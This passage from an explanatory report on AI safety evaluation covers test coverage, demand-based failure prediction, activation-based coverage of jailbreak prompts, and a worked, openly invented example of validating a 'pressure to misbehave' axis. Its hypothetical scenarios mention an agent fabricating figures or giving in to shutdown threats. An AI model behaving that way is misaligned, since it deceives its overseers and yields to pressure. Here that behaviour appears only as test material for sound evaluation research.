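This is good evidence that the categories are real groupings that people can recognize, but it doesn't show that the list is complete, because the researchers limited the number of categories in advance. A recognizable name also doesn't show that a category affects what the model does. Venhoff and colleagues point out that their autoencoder finds features that explain variation, which need not be the ones that cause behavior.

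They therefore tested causation separately. They took models that had not yet had reasoning training and pushed their activations toward particular categories at moments chosen with the help of the trained model. This recovered about 76% of the gap in mathematics scores between versions with and without reasoning training when that training used reinforcement learning, but only 11% when it used another model's worked solutions. The categories for both groups had scored about equally well on clarity, completeness and lack of overlap, so those scores did not predict the difference. The researchers attribute it to what each kind of training teaches, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the second group's categories were poor.

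Categories drawn from data are also limited by what the data contains. If every prompt in a collection is a single message, no method can discover from it that conversation length matters. Developers have reason to use both policies and data, because each may contain risks or distinctions that the other lacks. Whichever they use, they still need to check whether the resulting axes are related to failures.

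### Does a suite with more coverage find more faults?

Programmers have studied this question for decades using code coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that a test suite runs. A test can't find a bug in code it never runs, but running a faulty line doesn't always expose the fault, just as one weak prompt in a cell doesn't always expose a failure there.

*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) studied five large Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines of code. A tool generated thousands of faulty versions of each program by making small changes, such as reversing a condition. The researchers then randomly drew 31,000 suites from the developers' tests, 1,000 of each size for each program. For every suite, they measured coverage and the share of faulty versions it detected.

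Inozemtseva and Holmes found a moderate to strong correlation between coverage and fault detection when they ignored suite size. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was only low to moderate, and stricter kinds of coverage did no better. They concluded that coverage helps identify under-tested parts of a program but is a poor target for suite quality.

The concern about size applies to safety suites. The prompts in a suite of 1,000 will normally start with more different letters than those in a suite of 20, and the larger suite will also find more failures. Across suites of different sizes, the number of starting letters would therefore correlate with the number of failures found, even though a prompt's first letter has nothing to do with whether the system fails.

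Defenders of code coverage reply that experimenters should not hold test suite size constant. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), who include Holmes, make this case in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, and argue that size is not a confounding variable. Programmers may write one test per function, so suites grow as they cover more of the program. Large suites with low coverage and small suites with high coverage are rare in practice.

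Some data also support the defenders. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier study of 250 Java projects, led by Gopinath, in which statement coverage correlated strongly with the detection of artificial faults. Adding suite size to the statistical model did not improve its predictions. Gopinath's study compared different projects, while Inozemtseva and Holmes compared suites for the same project. Random suites of the same size also tend to have similar coverage, so there is little variation in coverage to correlate with fault detection.

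For AI test suites, the comparison at equal size is harder to dismiss. A language model can write thousands of prompts for the same few cells, so large suites with low coverage are easy to produce. Developers choosing between two suites of 1,000 prompts need to know whether the one that fills more cells will find more failures. In the simulated driving experiment, the set of events with slightly higher coverage contained far fewer genuine failures, which is one reason to doubt that it will.

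Some kinds of coverage do predict fault detection among test suites of equal size. Tambon and colleagues used a language model to estimate which requirements of a programming task each test checks. Their method directs the model's attention to one requirement and counts it as covered if the model then assigns the test a higher probability. On two sets of programming tasks, higher coverage went with better fault detection regardless of the number of tests. Tests generated to raise this kind of coverage revealed 49% and 57% of the faults, compared with 18% and 24% for tests generated to raise code coverage.

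This is encouraging for coverage that relies on a model's reading of the tests. But the requirements in these tasks also define what counts as a fault, so a test that checks a neglected requirement has a good chance of exposing a fault. An axis such as attack style has no such built-in connection to failure. Whether a system is weaker against role play than against slang has to be tested, and the answer may differ between systems.

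### Predicting failures from rated demands

A more direct test of the axes is whether an input's labels predict how the system will do on it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, using labels from a model that read the inputs. Their study therefore tests an automatic labeler, although the failures it predicts are wrong answers rather than unsafe behavior.

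The researchers wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand that a task can make. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five are areas of knowledge. The remaining two are how unusual the task is and how long a competent person would need for it. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 (5 or more), and the rubric gives three examples for each level. In one classic puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and someone moves the marble while she is away. Predicting where she will look for it might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

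A nineteenth axis records how hard it is to guess the answer. A question with four options gets 75%, because a random guess fails three times out of four. This axis and the last two demands don't describe any particular ability, but they affect the results. Without them, a model that does better on questions with fewer options might seem better at the subject those questions cover.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on each of the 18 demand scales, for a total of 289,944 ratings. Five people also rated a sample. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on the r<sub>WG</sub> index, which compares the spread of the ratings with the spread expected from random answers. They then settled on consensus ratings, and GPT-4o's agreement with these averaged 0.86.

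The paper calls the 0.86 an r<sub>WG</sub> score in one place and a rank correlation in another. The difference matters for a coverage claim because a labeler can rank questions perfectly and still assign them the wrong levels.

The ratings also revealed gaps in the benchmarks' content. Most had few or no questions that required spatial reasoning or understanding other minds. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also required several other abilities. Three benchmarks about reasoning over time covered only a narrow range of difficulty.

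To estimate a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues fitted a curve to its success rate at each level of demand. They used only questions on which no other demand was higher. The curve has roughly this form:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - d)}}$$

Here *d* is the demand, θ is the model's ability and *a* is how steeply the chance of success falls as demand rises. When demand equals ability, the chance of success is 50%. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences. If *a* were 1, it would correctly answer 79% of questions at demand level 3 and 33% at level 5.

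Unlike an average score, this estimate depends little on the mix of questions. Llama answered 62% of the natural science questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the hardest questions many times would push its average below 40% but leave its estimated ability at 4.3. A safety tester could likewise estimate how failures rise with pressure, and the result wouldn't depend on how many high-pressure scenarios the suite contained.

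### How well do the ratings predict?

For each of 15 language models, the researchers trained a simple program to predict from the 19 ratings whether the model would answer a question correctly. They compared it with two programs that used the question's wording instead. One used a numerical summary of the words, and the other was Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to make the same prediction.

The table shows AUROC, the probability that the program gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

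| Questions to predict | 19 ratings | Summary of words | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The ratings did no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but they did better on questions from new sources. The program that used a summary of the words fell to chance on new benchmarks, which suggests that it had learned features of particular benchmarks. The ratings held up better, so they seem to capture something more general than wording. A coverage claim needs axes like these because it is meant to apply to untested inputs.

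The ratings' lead over the fine-tuned model on new tasks is small, 0.81 to 0.79. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, which shares an author with the study, also describes the improvement in telling successes from failures as marginal and the gain in calibration as clearer. A program is well calibrated if the model succeeds about 70% of the time when the program predicts a 70% chance of success. On new benchmarks, the average calibration error was 0.04 for the ratings and 0.12 for the fine-tuned model.

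*Nature* published a later version of the study on April 1, 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of that version, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The 2025 preprint reports similar numbers for these two models, 0.88 and 0.87, but they are AUROC values for familiar tasks. The values for new tasks are 0.85 and 0.84.

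The 88% may also be an AUROC rather than the share of predictions that were right. Even if it is that share, it should be compared with a baseline of 71%, because GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly and a program that always predicted success would have been right that often.

Predictions were worse for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. On new benchmarks, AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o but only 0.71 for OpenAI's o1. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the battery had too few very hard questions to show where strong models fail. o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, so current models would need a harder set.

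Axes that predict well can still create too many cells for a coverage grid. Eighteen scales with six levels each make about 100 trillion cells. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the axes predicted almost as well as all 19, partly because many axes are correlated. But even six axes with six levels each would make 46,656 cells, and 16,108 questions could fill at most 35% of them. They avoided this problem by fitting curves to the ratings and predicting from them instead of counting cells.

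This study differs most from safety testing in what counts as failure. A model fails a science question because the demand exceeds its ability, but it fails a safety test when it does something it should have refused or avoided, and greater ability can make that failure worse. Yu and colleagues note that GPT-5 could be judged less safe than GPT-2 because it can help design weapons and GPT-2 can't. A high demand for knowledge on a dangerous chemistry question might therefore predict a safe outcome from a weak model and a harmful one from a strong model.

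Ability ratings would still be useful in a safety suite, since they could separate systems that refuse from systems that can't do the task. But they don't measure a system's tendency to comply, deceive or give in to pressure. Zhou and colleagues encourage others to add scales for such tendencies. Their results show that ratings by a model can predict failures on unfamiliar inputs, so the same test is worth running on axes such as attack style and pressure.

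### Coverage without named axes

All the axes so far depend on a person or a model describing how inputs differ. Researchers have also tried to identify these differences from the system's internals. The oldest such method, neuron coverage, applies the idea of code coverage to a neural network, measuring the share of neurons that at least one input activates strongly.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (*RACC*, 2026) tested five measures of this type on three open chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. They also tested their own method, RACC, which uses only safety-related activation patterns. They measured how much coverage rose when they added different kinds of prompts to suites of harmful prompts from two benchmarks, SorryBench and ORBench.

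| Prompts added | Neuron measures: SorryBench, ORBench | RACC: SorryBench, ORBench |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +9%, +8% | +6%, +11% |
| Rewordings of existing prompts | +8%, +22% | +2%, +7% |
| Harmless prompts | +22%, +43% | +1%, +3% |
| Prompts that had defeated the model's safeguards | +10%, +13% | +8%, +18% |

Harmless prompts raised neuron coverage the most, although they can't show whether a model refuses harmful requests. New topics activate new neurons, even when the topics are unrelated to safety. The simplest measure, the share of neurons activated, was useless because the original suites already activated nearly every neuron.

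Neuron coverage was also a poor guide to choosing tests. In one experiment, half of the candidate prompts were harmless or reworded, so about 50% of a random selection would be useful. On SorryBench, only 25% of the prompts that neuron coverage ranked in the top half were useful, compared with 70% for RACC.

RACC starts from a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts. The researchers record the model's activations for these prompts in its middle layers and use principal component analysis to find the 64 directions along which the activations vary most. They then measure how far each test prompt lies along each direction:

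$$f_j(x) = v_j^{T}\,(h(x) - \mu_0)$$

Here *h(x)* is the model's activation for prompt *x*, μ<sub>0</sub> is the average activation over the calibration set, and *v<sub>j</sub>* is direction *j*. A direction counts as covered if at least one prompt scores above a threshold on it. On the chat model Vicuna, the original SorryBench suite covered 53% of the directions, or about 34 of 64. Five other measures count things like pairs of directions that a single prompt activates together. Each percentage in the table is the average of all six measures.

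One advantage of this approach is that nobody has to assign prompts to levels, so a labeler can't inflate coverage by misfiling them. Another is that the distinctions come from the system under test, which may separate prompts that fall in the same policy category. These distinctions still bear some relation to human categories, since suites of 100 prompts scored 52% higher when the prompts came from ten categories of harm than when they came from two.

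RACC also helped find failures. Wei and colleagues assembled pools in which 30% of the prompts had defeated a model's safeguards and used coverage to decide which batches to pick first. Halfway through, RACC had picked an average of 110 to 115 successful prompts, depending on the version, and neuron coverage had picked 89. The comparison doesn't show whether RACC would do better than a grid of named categories, which most developers use.

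The main drawback is that nobody knows what the directions mean. If a report shows that the tests missed "privacy" combined with "role play", a tester knows what to write next and a regulator knows what to ask about, but neither can do much with a finding that the tests missed direction 41. Testers also need access to the model's activations, which outsiders don't have for most commercial systems.

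Scores are also hard to compare across models, because each model has its own directions. With the same threshold, the original SorryBench suite covered about half of the directions on Vicuna and Llama but 99% on Qwen, so adding prompts could barely raise Qwen's score. The researchers offer a way to set the thresholds from the calibration data, but a score of 80% on two models would still refer to different sets of directions.

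The choice of calibration prompts can also leave axes out. In another experiment, the researchers calibrated RACC on two categories of harm and then scored suites of 100 prompts. Suites from the same two categories averaged 0.44. Scores fell as the overlap decreased, but suites that shared one category with the calibration set scored only 10% lower, and suites that shared none scored only 25% lower. A high RACC score therefore doesn't establish that a suite contains the harms the calibration set was meant to represent.

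The 64 directions also may not be the ones that matter. Principal component analysis picks the directions with the most variation among the calibration prompts, so Venhoff and colleagues' warning about variation and causes applies here too. Having a model name each direction from examples, as they do for features, could make the directions readable. But as with any other label, people would have to check whether the prompts that activate a direction named "appeals to authority" really have that in common.

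## How should the dimensions of a safety test space be validated?

Testers can validate an axis with checks that it could fail. The least expensive checks should come first, so that a bad axis fails before anyone pays for hundreds of human labels. Testers need to decide in advance which results would make them merge two levels, rewrite the definition or drop the axis, because anyone who sets the thresholds after seeing the results can justify keeping almost any axis.

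Suppose a developer wants to sort 1,200 scenarios for an AI agent by "pressure on the system to misbehave", with the levels none, mild and strong. The labeler marks 700 as none, 380 as mild and 120 as strong. Crossing these three levels with ten risk categories makes 30 cells. The scenarios and all their results are invented.

### Defining the levels

The developer defines pressure to misbehave as any reward for misbehaving, or any downside to behaving properly, that is stated or clearly implied in a scenario. Minor rewards and downsides count as mild pressure, and major ones as strong pressure. Most disputes will be about borderline cases, so the definition needs to include examples of them.

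| Boundary case | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A report is due at noon, and the agent can finish it honestly by then | None | Honest work costs nothing |
| A report is due at noon, and only made-up figures would be ready | Mild | Honesty means missing a deadline |
| A user repeats a harmful request five times, politely | Mild | Refusing means disappointing the user again |
| A manager will shut the agent down if figures are missing | Strong | Honesty has a serious stated cost |
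| A user says a child will die without dangerous instructions | Strong | The stated cost is serious, even if the story is implausible |

The checklist in *Measuring what Matters* includes defining the construct precisely, stating what the definition leaves out and measuring any sub-components separately. Pressure has at least two sub-components, threats and rewards. If the people writing the definition can't agree on how a bribe compares with a threat, they should split pressure into two dimensions. If they can only define strong pressure as "the kind that makes systems fail", they should start again, because strong pressure would then predict failure by definition.

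In tests with several turns, another model often plays the user, and it may press harder or more gently than the scenario description specifies. The label should therefore describe the messages the tested system received.

### Two human readers

The developer draws 100 scenarios at random from each of the automatic labeler's levels, since a simple random sample of 300 would contain only about 30 it had labeled strong. Two people then label the 300 scenarios without seeing each other's labels or the automatic ones.

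| | Reader B: none | Reader B: mild | Reader B: strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: none | 96 | 12 | 0 |
| Reader A: mild | 14 | 70 | 12 |
| Reader A: strong | 0 | 8 | 88 |

The readers agree on 254 scenarios (85%), with a kappa of 0.77. Agreement is 88% for "none" and 90% for "strong," but only 75% for "mild."

Imran and Zaman (2026) treat a labeling model as a measuring instrument in *OLAF*, a position paper on labeling in software engineering. For one labeling task, they suggest a reference set of 50 to 100 items on which at least two experts reach a kappa of 0.6 or more. The readers' kappa of 0.77 is well above that minimum, but a kappa of 0.6 from 100 items is a loose standard, because the 95% interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.76 if the items divide evenly between two labels.

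The next step depends on where people disagree about the labels. If the disputes cluster around one kind of scenario, such as emotional appeals, the developer should rewrite that part of the definition and have people label a fresh sample. If people keep confusing mild with none after the rewrite, the developer should merge the two levels. If people still agree barely more than chance would predict, the developer should drop the axis, because no labeler can be validated against labels that unstable.

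Readers should also be able to mark a prompt as not belonging in the suite. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter on red teaming as measurement, *Application*, describes a prompt set that labeled as harmful a request for tips on using adult dating apps. A system that answers such a prompt hasn't failed, even if the prompt is labeled harmful.

### Checking the labeler level by level

The readers settle their disagreements by discussion, and the developer compares the results with the labeler's levels. Each row of the table covers the 100 scenarios drawn from one of those levels.

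| Labeler's level | Scenarios in the suite | Readers: none | Readers: mild | Readers: strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 92 | 7 | 1 |
| Mild | 380 | 15 | 74 | 11 |
| Strong | 120 | 1 | 9 | 90 |

The labeler's "strong" labels are correct 90% of the time, but it also misses many strong scenarios, which becomes clear only after the developer scales each row up to the whole suite. About 108 of the 120 scenarios labeled strong really are strong, as are about 42 of those labeled mild and 7 of those labeled none. The labeler therefore identifies about 108 of 157 strong scenarios, or 69%. In the sample, it identifies 90 of 102, or 88%, because the developer deliberately oversampled scenarios labeled strong.

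The 69% is uncertain because the estimate of 7 strong scenarios under none comes from a single scenario in the sample. The true number could plausibly be close to 40.

If people agree with each other but not with the automatic labeler, the axis is sound and the labeler needs better instructions or a replacement. If no automatic labeler can separate two levels that people separate easily, the developer can either keep the levels and pay for human labels or merge them.

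### Edits, other axes and other languages

The labeler could still be agreeing with the readers because of surface cues, which paired edits can expose. The developer edits 60 scenarios and has people confirm each edit. The labeler keeps its label for 57 of 60 rewordings that leave the pressure unchanged. It changes its label for 52 of 60 edits that turn mild pressure into strong, but for only 24 of 60 that turn none into mild. If clearer instructions don't raise the last figure, the developer has a reason to merge none and mild. If the labeler had kept its label after most edits at both boundaries, its labels would be unfit for use however well they matched the readers'.

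Next, the developer should compare each axis with the others. Suppose the readers' ratings of pressure and seriousness of harm correlate at 0.2, while the labeler's correlate at 0.7. The labeler is probably rating both from one impression, so the developer should ask about them in separate calls and check again. If the readers' ratings correlated at 0.9 instead, the suite would hardly separate the two properties. The developer would then have to add scenarios that separate them, such as polite requests for dangerous help, or report a single axis.

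*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this kind of comparison to 56 whole benchmarks. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) looks within a single tool, Petri, and examines the 38 default dimensions on which it scores a system's behavior, using eight Norwegian safety and legal scenarios. Thirteen dimensions never registered anything, and eight registered something in fewer than 5% of transcripts. Three more appeared often enough but didn't clearly distinguish the models under test. The other 14 overlapped so much that four combinations of them accounted for 80% of the variation.

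Those are scores of outputs, but the result is still a reason for caution when planning a grid with many axes. It is weaker evidence for deleting particular dimensions, because eight scenarios are too few to show that a dimension is useless, and a dimension that almost never registers may be there to catch a rare failure.

To compare languages, the developer translates 50 scenarios with strong pressure into Hindi. The labeler marks 46 of them as strong in English and 35 in Hindi. Hindi readers then label the translations. If they still see strong pressure, the labeler is inaccurate in Hindi, and the developer should fix it before comparing Hindi coverage with English coverage. If the readers also see less pressure, the translation may have softened the threats, or the definition may need boundary cases written by Hindi speakers.

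### Does pressure predict failure?

The developer next runs the system on 600 scenarios that weren't used to write the definition. Readers have confirmed the pressure level of each scenario, with 200 at each level, so labeling errors can't hide differences between the levels. The system misbehaves in 8 scenarios without pressure (4%), 10 with mild pressure (5%) and 38 with strong pressure (19%).

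Strong pressure is clearly associated with failure, but the strong scenarios may simply contain more requests for hacking, so the developer still has to compare pressure levels within each risk category. Every scenario also needs the same number of attempts, because retrying only the strong scenarios could create the whole difference between levels. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Even with 50 attempts, the chance is about 40%.

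The one-point difference between "none" and "mild" could easily be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from about −3 to +5 points. Detecting a true difference of one point with 80% probability would take about 6,700 scenarios per level. A developer can therefore rarely prove that two levels are equivalent, but can decide that any difference between them is too small to justify separate cells.

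The case for merging "none" and "mild" is fairly strong. People disagree most about "mild", the labeler misses most edits that turn "none" into "mild", and the system fails about equally often at both levels. With two levels, "strong" and "not strong", the readers' kappa rises to 0.85 and the grid shrinks to 20 cells. The labeler still needs work, because merging doesn't recover the roughly 49 strong scenarios that it labeled "none" or "mild". The developer should keep the original labels, because another system might fail under mild pressure.

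If failure rates did not differ between levels of pressure in any of several systems, the developer should drop the pressure axis from any coverage figure meant to show where failures might remain. The axis could stay in the test suite if a policy requires tests under pressure.

### Anchors and published counts

The 300 scenarios that people have labeled can serve as the anchor set. Imran and Zaman recommend relabeling the reference set whenever the model, prompt or settings change, then comparing agreement and the distribution of labels. Their set of 50 to 100 items would catch a large shift but often miss one that affects 5% of inputs. A new version of the labeler is suspect if it changes the labels of many anchor scenarios, but if every version draws the boundary in a different place, the definition is too vague and needs rewriting.

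The published table should show how many scenarios people confirmed in each cell as well as how many the labeler put there.

| Strong-pressure cell | Labeled | Read | Confirmed | Most that could be mislabeled (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 40 | 20 | 20 | 4 of 40 |
| Fraud | 12 | 12 | 10 | 2 of 12, all read |
| Weapons | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 of 2, all read |

The labeler put at least one scenario in each of the three cells. After the audit, the weapons cell is empty unless a genuine weapons scenario was placed in another cell. If many cells hold only one or two confirmed scenarios, the developer should write more scenarios or merge levels before calculating a failure rate for any of those cells.

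### What would a full audit cost?

An audit without errors doesn't prove that the labels are free of errors. If a share *e* of a large cell's labels is wrong, the chance of finding no error in *n* randomly chosen inputs is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the value of *e* that makes this chance 5%:

$$e_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a reader checks 20 inputs in a cell and finds no labeling errors, the 95% upper limit on the cell's error rate is about 14%. Lowering that limit below 5% takes 59 inputs with no errors. For 100 cells, that means 5,900 human labels, or about 200 hours of reading at two minutes each, and a second reader doubles that time.

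Even 5,900 labels may not be enough. A cell with a true error rate of 1% has a 45% chance of at least one error in 59 inputs, and allowing one error raises the requirement to 93 inputs per cell. The 95% confidence also applies to each cell separately, so if every cell had an error rate of 5%, about five of the 100 would still pass. Testers who want 95% confidence in all the cells together need 149 error-free inputs in each, or 14,900 in total.

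Testers can reduce the number of labels they need by merging the ten levels on each axis into five. This leaves 25 cells, which need 1,475 labels at 59 per cell, but a full cell may then contain only one of the four original combinations. Testers can also audit levels instead of cells. If they choose 590 inputs so that every risk category and every attack style has 59, and people check both labels on each input, they can put an upper limit on the error rate for each of the 20 levels. But this audit could miss errors specific to one combination, such as when a labeler recognizes slang in general but misses it in requests about weapons.

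A statistical model can assume that error rates in related cells are similar but not identical, so that labels from one cell help estimate the error rates in others. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend explicit modeling for benchmark results generally. Sharing labels this way would make the estimates for cells with few labels steadier, but it would also pull the estimate for a cell with an unusually high error rate toward the average.

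Showing only that a cell is covered takes far less reading than any of this. Testers need one input that really belongs in the cell, not the cell's error rate, so a reader can stop at the first confirmed input and move on to the next cell.

This reduces the reading needed for the earlier suite of 1,000 inputs, where 95 cells appeared occupied but only 60 were. In an occupied cell, about 88% of the inputs are genuine, so readers need to read 1.1 inputs on average to find a genuine one, or about 68 for all 60 cells. They have to read every input in the other 35 cells, which adds about 84. Reading these roughly 150 inputs would correct the reported coverage from 95% to 60%. Requiring five confirmed inputs per cell would take a little over 400 readings. An audit with 59 inputs per cell isn't possible in this suite because the average cell has only ten.

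More than half of the effort in this kind of audit goes to doubtful cells, where a mistake matters most. A reader who wrongly accepts one stray in fifty would still add one or two false cells, so a second person should check every cell that depends on a single input. The resulting cell count is a minimum, since genuine inputs may be in the wrong cells. The audit also provides little information about error rates, so testers who want failure rates for each level still need a random sample.

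### What the published proposals add

None of the main proposals for validating AI tests was designed for labels on test inputs, but each covers part of the problem. *Measuring what Matters*, by Andrew Bean and colleagues, offers the most practical one, a checklist organized under eight recommendations and based on their review of 445 benchmarks. The review also found that only 16% of the articles reviewed used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

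A coverage claim would be stronger if developers followed the checklist's recommendations to sample from the whole space of relevant tasks, verify every item in an automatically generated dataset, and examine whether failures correlate with something other than the intended construct. Checking every item would catch a misfiled prompt if the reviewers also looked at its labels. However, the checklist does not include a recommendation to measure the errors of a model that sorts inputs into categories.

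The review also shows that validity is hard to judge consistently. Two reviewers coded each of 46 articles, and their average kappa over 30 questions was 0.52, below the 0.6 that Imran and Zaman ask of experts. The researchers also used an automatic labeler, GPT-4o mini, to screen articles for relevance. It scored an F1 of 84% on a test set of 50, then kept 522 of 2,189 articles. The researchers acknowledge that it may have discarded relevant articles that nobody then read.

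Salaudeen and colleagues instead let the claim determine what evidence is needed, and they describe validity as a process rather than a checklist. For a claim about something they measured directly, testers mainly have to show that the test covers the relevant cases and that the result holds where people will apply it. If they use one measurement to predict another, they have to show that the prediction is accurate. A claim about an abstract construct needs all of this evidence, plus evidence that the measure tracks that construct and no other. Claims that could do more harm if wrong also need stronger evidence.

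A developer can therefore save work on the pressure axis by making a narrower claim. Two readers can check in an afternoon that the suite contains 60 scenarios in which someone threatens to shut the agent down, but showing that it covers "strong pressure" requires most of the procedure above.

Gautam and colleagues consider cases where there are no labels to compare with, such as a Norwegian public agency that must choose between language models when no Norwegian safety benchmark exists. In their tool, SimpleAudit, one model plays the user and another grades the conversation. They ask whether the scores respond to a known difference in safety, whether they depend more on the tested model than on the user and grader models, and whether they stay stable when the test is repeated.

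For the known difference, they compared ordinary models with copies whose ability to refuse had been removed. With the more reliable graders and simulated users, the scores separated the two with an AUROC of 0.89 to 1.00. The tested model had the largest influence on scores, with a partial η² of 0.52, compared with 0.28 for the model playing the user and 0.25 for the grader. (Partial η² measures each factor's share of the variation after setting aside the other factors, so the values needn't add up to 1.)

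On the 100-point scale, the score from a single run of an ordinary model differed from the ten-run average by a mean of 8.3 points, and the score from nine runs differed by 0.9. The second figure makes the tool look more reliable than it is, because the nine runs were among the ten used to compute the average. If the runs are independent, the ten-run average typically differs from the long-run average by nearly three points.

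Researchers could run similar checks on labelers without any human labels, but passing them would prove little. A program that only searches for deadline words could pass if the strong scenarios happened to mention deadlines. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't establish construct validity. They exclude "complete hazard coverage" from the claims it can support, and they propose testing it on deliberately bad instruments.

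Their experiments also bear directly on pressure as an axis. When GPT-5 played the user, scores for the safe models fell so far that the differences between them almost disappeared, whereas a weak model in the same role applied too little pressure. The scenario descriptions were identical in both cases, so a label based on the description alone would not have captured the difference in pressure.

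### Is agreement with people enough?

Researchers disagree about how much of this evidence an axis needs. Critics sometimes underrate the case for stopping at human agreement. "Strong pressure" has no physical cause that a laboratory could detect. If the developer defines it as what careful readers recognize under written rules, agreeing with those readers is nearly the same as being correct. Comparing labels with human judgments also gives the error rates needed to correct totals. But the results apply only to inputs like those in the sample.

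Researchers in Messick's tradition ask for the wider evidence because they treat every kind of validity as part of construct validity. Cronbach and Meehl expected researchers to place each construct in a network of known relations with other constructs and with observable things. Salaudeen and colleagues agree that claims about constructs need the wider evidence, but they point out that such networks mostly don't exist for AI systems. Nobody has an established theory of how pressure, deception and ability should be related in a language model, so testers can't be sure which correlations should count against a label.

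Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen objected in 2007 to treating every kind of validity as part of construct validity. As Salaudeen and colleagues explain their view, a test that reliably predicts a useful result can be valid for that purpose even if nobody can say exactly what it measures. Many safety testers would find this view attractive because they build suites to find failures, and an axis that helps them find more serves that purpose even if people dispute its name.

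Usefulness should not be the only standard for a published coverage claim, however. Testers can measure it only against failures that have already occurred in systems they have tested, so an axis for a catastrophic misuse that no system has yet assisted would look useless. A predictive label can also mislead if its name is wrong. For example, "strong pressure" might predict failure only because the scenarios with that label are longer. The developer could still use the label to choose tests, but a regulator who read that the system had faced strong pressure would be misinformed.

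The sensible standard therefore depends on who will use the label. A team that uses axes only to decide which prompts to write next can judge the axes by their results. A developer that publishes an axis's name needs support from human agreement and paired edits, because readers will take the name literally. If the developer also suggests that few failures remain, it needs predictive evidence too.

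### What official guidance asks for

Companies can use the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to meet their obligations under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which contains the code's rules for the most advanced models, requires companies that sign it to ensure that the evaluations in a full risk assessment have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. In measurement research, internal validity usually means that a result reflects what was tested rather than a flaw in the method, and external validity means that it holds outside the test.

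The chapter's appendix on model evaluations doesn't mention coverage of a test space or the accuracy of labels on test inputs. It lists internal validity, which badly mislabeled inputs would plausibly undermine, but not construct validity. The closest it comes to a coverage rule is a requirement to test safety measures at a "breadth and depth" suited to how much the company relies on them. A company could offer a coverage figure as evidence of breadth without having to explain who assigned the labels. Lighter evaluations between full assessments, including automated ones, don't have to follow the appendix.

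RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that may promote the same three qualities and groups them by evaluation stage: design, implementation, execution and documentation.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States, gives more detailed advice. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to define the construct, justify the choice of tasks, consider "coverage across the space of relevant tasks" and validate automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample. The advice on validating scores would suit labelers well, but it concerns the grading of answers. The document mainly covers existing capability tests. It excludes red teaming, tests of how a model tends to behave and the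 building of new evaluations, which is where most of the coverage claims discussed here arise.

It warns that automating grading can push evaluators toward whatever a machine can score easily. The same risk applies to axes, because a developer who keeps only those that a model labels reliably could end up with "mentions a deadline" in place of "pressure to misbehave".

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published two voluntary guidance documents in draft. The first, announced in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, aims to support the validity, transparency and reproducibility of benchmark tests. The announcement doesn't mention coverage claims. The second, released in August and open for public comment until October 6, describes a four-stage method for building assessments around an organization's own goals (*The TEVV-Athlon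 Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, 2026).

NIST researchers Keller, Steed and Bergman write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that many evaluations don't state precisely what they measured. Their open questions include how to develop construct validity and how to validate models that judge other models.
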